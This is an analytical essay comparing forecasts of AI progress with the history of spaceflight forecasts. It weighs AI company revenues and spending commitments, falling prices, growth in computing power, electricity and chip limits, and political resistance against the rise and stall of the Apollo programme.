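Critics of AI forecasts cite the Moon base because that prediction failed so memorably. Their opponents could just as easily cite Lee de Forest, the American inventor whose early vacuum tube made electronic amplifiers possible. In February 1957 de Forest said that nobody would ever travel to the Moon and return, regardless of future advances. Apollo 8 flew around the Moon and returned less than twelve years later.

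Survivorship bias usually makes forecasters look more accurate than they were, because people repeat the predictions that came true. It can also make them look less accurate, because a failed forecast with paintings of domed cities is much easier to remember than a dull one that came true, such as cheap communication by satellite.

A hand-picked failure is weak evidence of how often bold forecasts fail. Suppose somebody has no idea what the failure rate is and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, so that their average estimate is 50 per cent. If they draw one bold forecast at random and find that it failed, their estimate should rise to 67 per cent. But the Moon base forecast was hand-picked. Even if only 10 per cent of bold forecasts fail, a collection of 100 independent ones has a more than 99.99 per cent chance of containing at least one failure. Someone looking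 for a failure would almost certainly find one whether the rate was 10 per cent or 90, so finding it should hardly change their estimate.

The case shows that a forecast can be wrong even when governments, engineers and expert panels all believe it. To learn how often such forecasts fail, people need lists of forecasts written before the results were known. On Kahn and Wiener's list, the computing forecasts did far better than the rest. That slightly favours forecasts of AI progress, since AI runs on computers, but it is only one list from 1967.

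RAND's panels expected both a lunar base and a machine that could excel at an IQ test by 1990, and neither existed in 2000. AI models now answer far harder questions than those in an IQ test, so the automation panel was about three decades too early, while there is still no lunar base. Someone comparing the two forecasts in 2000 would have had little reason to expect either one to come true before the other.

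How far ahead a forecast looks also matters. RAND's experts did well with the Moon landing, which was near and funded, and badly with the lunar base, which was distant and unfunded. A forecast about the AI models of 2027 resembles the landing forecast because it rests on data centres that companies are already building, while a forecast about AI in 2045 is much more like the lunar base forecast.

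### Who pays

Communications of the ACM recalls Robert Heinlein's story "The Man Who Sold the Moon", in which an eccentric businessman funds a 1978 Moon landing, partly by promising to cancel postage stamps at a temporary lunar post office. Nobody found customers for a real Moon landing. Taxpayers paid for Apollo during a dramatic expansion of federal spending, and *Fifty-Four Years* puts the cost at roughly $280 billion in 2026 dollars.

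AI companies have customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 per cent of its revenue, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Its costs included a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. A company that nearly covers its costs while growing this fast is in a very different position from NASA, whose Moon programme depended on an annual vote in Congress.

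But Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than three times the cost of Apollo, and about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nolan reports that revenue grew by 47 per cent in that quarter, down from 144 per cent in the quarter before. The company had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can keep its promises only if sales keep growing quickly or investors provide much more money.

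Like the Shuttle, a data centre costs nearly as much when it is idle as when it is busy. A company that has signed up for capacity must pay for it even if customers don't come. *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filing listed at least $518 billion of commitments over ten years, and that the company could not cancel about 80 per cent of them.

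There were signs of weaker demand in the autumn of 2026:

- Ramp, a payments company with data from more than 85,000 American businesses, found that spending by the heaviest users of AI peaked in July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told investors that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September. The market had expected nearly $70 billion, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售*, from the Chinese business news service Yicai.
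- On 14 October the share price of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell by 15 per cent. 吕 also blames worries about inflation and interest rates.

These figures cover only a few months, and Ramp's customers may not be typical. Spending can also stay flat while businesses use more AI, since a business that buys ten times as much at a tenth of the price spends the same amount. Zhao describes roughly this pattern, with use still rising quickly while cheap models, many of them free to download, keep total spending down.

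Cegłowski's argument about airliners applies best here. If most customers decide that last year's models are good enough, they will keep using AI but will not pay for the next, much more expensive generation, so somebody else would have to fund it.

For now, much of the money for AI comes from large technology companies. In June, *AI data centers*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Past that point, the companies have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings. Lenders and shareholders can change their minds as quickly as Congress did in the 1960s.

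### The price of a launch and the price of an answer

NASA reached its milestones through a rising budget, without help from falling spaceflight prices. In AI, prices are falling fast. Roodman and Bye measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47 per cent every quarter, or 13-fold a year.

In one of their examples, a model that OpenAI released in January 2025 got 75 per cent of science questions right at an average price of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, more than 700 times less. The price of launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit has fallen about fivefold since the late 1990s, a drop that would take seven and a half months at a rate of 13-fold a year.

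The gap is so wide that measurement errors are unlikely to close it, but there are reasons to discount it. Roodman and Bye themselves call test scores an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The price of a new level of performance also falls fastest just after a company first reaches that level, and two years later the price is falling less than fivefold a year.

One reader of their article suggested that investors were subsidising the prices. That cannot explain much in Anthropic's case, since raising its prices by about 3 per cent would have covered its third-quarter operating loss if customers had bought as much. Another reader made the stronger objection that a business using AI for real work also pays for failed attempts, for checking, and for a person to approve the result. Those costs probably fall much more slowly. Similarly, a lower launch price does not make the capsule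 or the space station cheaper.

Also, the 13-fold figure is about repeating old results more cheaply, not going beyond them. AI companies still spend more on each new generation of models, just as a Mars expedition would have cost NASA more than another trip to the Moon. Cheaper old results help pay for new ones only if customers use so much more AI that their total spending rises.

### The growth of computing power

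The closest match for NASA's budget in the 1960s is the amount of computing power companies buy. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

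NASA's spending growth also slowed before it stopped. A slowdown from sixfold to 2.5-fold might also come before a stop, but 2.5-fold is still faster than NASA's spending grew in its best year. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate would already be badly wrong.

Spending is the present trend that looks least sustainable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. That annual rate is not far below NASA's peak annual budget of roughly $50 billion in today's money. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year. If that continued for six more years, Anthropic would spend about $164 trillion a year, more than the output of the world economy. This growth therefore cannot continue, for the same reason that NASA's could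 not.

AI need not decline as NASA did, though, when spending stops growing. A Saturn V could fly only once, so after production stopped, each launch used up part of a fixed stock, whereas an AI chip works for years. With sales of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, the past year's sales make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. If sales stayed at that level and no chips wore out, total computing power would still grow by 60 per cent in the first year, 38 per cent in the second and 27 per cent in the third.

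Better chips and software also get more work from the same amount of computing power. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. NASA had no similar gains, and the last Saturn V carried little more than the first.

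### Electricity, chips and the limits of the method

Rocket engines were already close to their chemical limit by the mid-1960s, while no comparable limit is in sight for AI. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence to use very little power. But this does not prove that engineers can match the brain with chips and neural networks, which is what Brooks doubts.

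The nearer limits are practical. According to Epoch AI, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. If the figure is 30 gigawatts, seven doublings would take it past the world's current average electricity generation of about 3,500 gigawatts. More efficient chips can delay that point, but long before then AI would need many new power stations and transmission lines, which take years to build.

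In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) report that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, already limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Even so, they calculate that two years of chip production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of autumn 2026. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Anthropic's accounts support this, since the company blames its third-quarter loss mainly on the high price of computing bought at short notice. The Shuttle, by contrast, got far less cargo than its planners had expected.

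A limit on one kind of progress does not always stop the kind that people turn out to need. Cegłowski correctly noted in his talk that processors had stopped getting faster in about 2005 because faster ones overheated. Chip companies responded by putting several processors on each chip. He took this as a sign that the great years of computing were over, but neural networks happen to suit hardware that does many calculations at once. In 1961 Stine assumed that a new kind of vehicle would always arrive in time to get past such limits, but for spacecraft none did.

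### Machines that help to build their successors

AI helps with AI research, whereas a better rocket did nothing to help engineers design the next one. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson (2026) measures how much OpenAI's researchers use programming agents by what that use would cost at the prices customers pay. If AI speeds up the research that improves it, progress could continue after spending levels off, or even accelerate. The history of spaceflight can't show how likely that is.

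The evidence for such a speed-up is still weaker than the growth in use suggests. Use that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, so a researcher who used $1,000 worth of agents this month would use about $4 million worth in the same month a year from now. That growth must soon slow. Use is also an input, like NASA's budget. It measures how much AI the researchers consume, not how much faster they make discoveries. They still have to test their ideas on scarce chips, and an agent that writes code faster does not shorten the time an experiment takes.

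AI is doing useful research in at least one difficult field, mathematics. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may be because mathematicians have become more willing to mention it. AI is also still improving. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on an index that combines many tests. The leading score in mid-September was 166.

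However, new records offer only limited reassurance, because they can result from earlier spending. NASA's greatest achievements came after its spending had begun to fall, and the AI models of late 2026 likewise depend on chips that companies ordered in 2025 or earlier.

### Political resistance

Many Americans thought the government spent too much on Apollo, and many people now object to AI. Some oppose new data centres near their homes and complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

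Some of the resistance comes from inside the industry. In September leaders of several AI companies supported calls to slow the development of the most advanced models, citing safety. In *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, Hsiao (2026) notes that a coordinated slowdown would also give the companies some financial relief, since they must pay for both new research and the capacity to serve existing customers. But Hsiao finds no public evidence that costs motivated the calls.

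The comparison with the 1960s has limits. Congress could end the Moon programme by doing nothing, because NASA needed new money every year. AI companies have their own money, so a government that wants to stop them has to pass a law and enforce it. If a town refuses a data centre, the company may just build it in another town, although enough refusals would raise costs and cause delays.

A determined American government could do much more. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China, so American law alone could slow most of the industry. Rivalry with China gives politicians a reason not to try, as rivalry with the Soviet Union gave them a reason to pay for Apollo. The space race effectively ended when Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. The AI race has no agreed finishing line, so it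 may last longer, but it could lose support if voters come to fear AI more than they fear China.

### What would make spaceflight the better guide?

As of late 2026, AI differs from spaceflight more than it resembles it, mainly because AI has paying users and its prices are falling. Both conditions could change, and the table lists events that would make the two histories more alike.

| | What happened in spaceflight | A similar event in AI |
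|---|---|---|
| Customers | Nobody but governments paid for people to go beyond low Earth orbit | Total spending by users stops growing while companies still owe hundreds of billions for computing |
| Price | The Shuttle cost many times its planners' estimate | The price of a given level of performance stops falling |
| Inputs | NASA's spending fell by 28 per cent between fiscal 1966 and 1969 | Sales of AI computing power fall for a year or more |
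| Technical limits | Chemical engines came close to their maximum exhaust speed | Test scores level off for several years while computing power keeps growing |
| Politics | Nixon and Congress declined to pay for a base | A national law caps the size of new models or data centres |

A long fall in chip sales, combined with flat spending by users, would be the strongest sign. Either alone could have a harmless explanation, since buyers might be waiting for a better chip, or prices might have fallen faster than use rose. Together they would mean that AI had lost the growing income that spaceflight never had, and forecasts that extend the progress of 2023 to 2026 would deserve as little trust as Stine's curves.

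If companies kept buying computing power but their models stopped improving, the most likely explanation would be that current kinds of neural networks had reached their limit. This technical sign would support Brooks more than the critics who write about money. Models have not stalled in this way so far, but test scores can hide a stall for a while because developers learn to do well on whatever people measure.

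These signs would probably appear in orders for equipment before they appeared in new models. NASA stopped ordering parts for new Saturn Vs eleven months before the first Moon landing. The equivalent for AI would be cancelled contracts for memory chips, power stations and data centres, which might come in the same year as the most impressive model yet.

Even if every company stopped training new AI models tomorrow, more would remain than after Apollo. People could still use the existing models, and engineers would probably keep finding ways to run them more cheaply. By contrast, nobody could travel to the Moon for half a century after the last Saturn Vs had flown or gone to museums.
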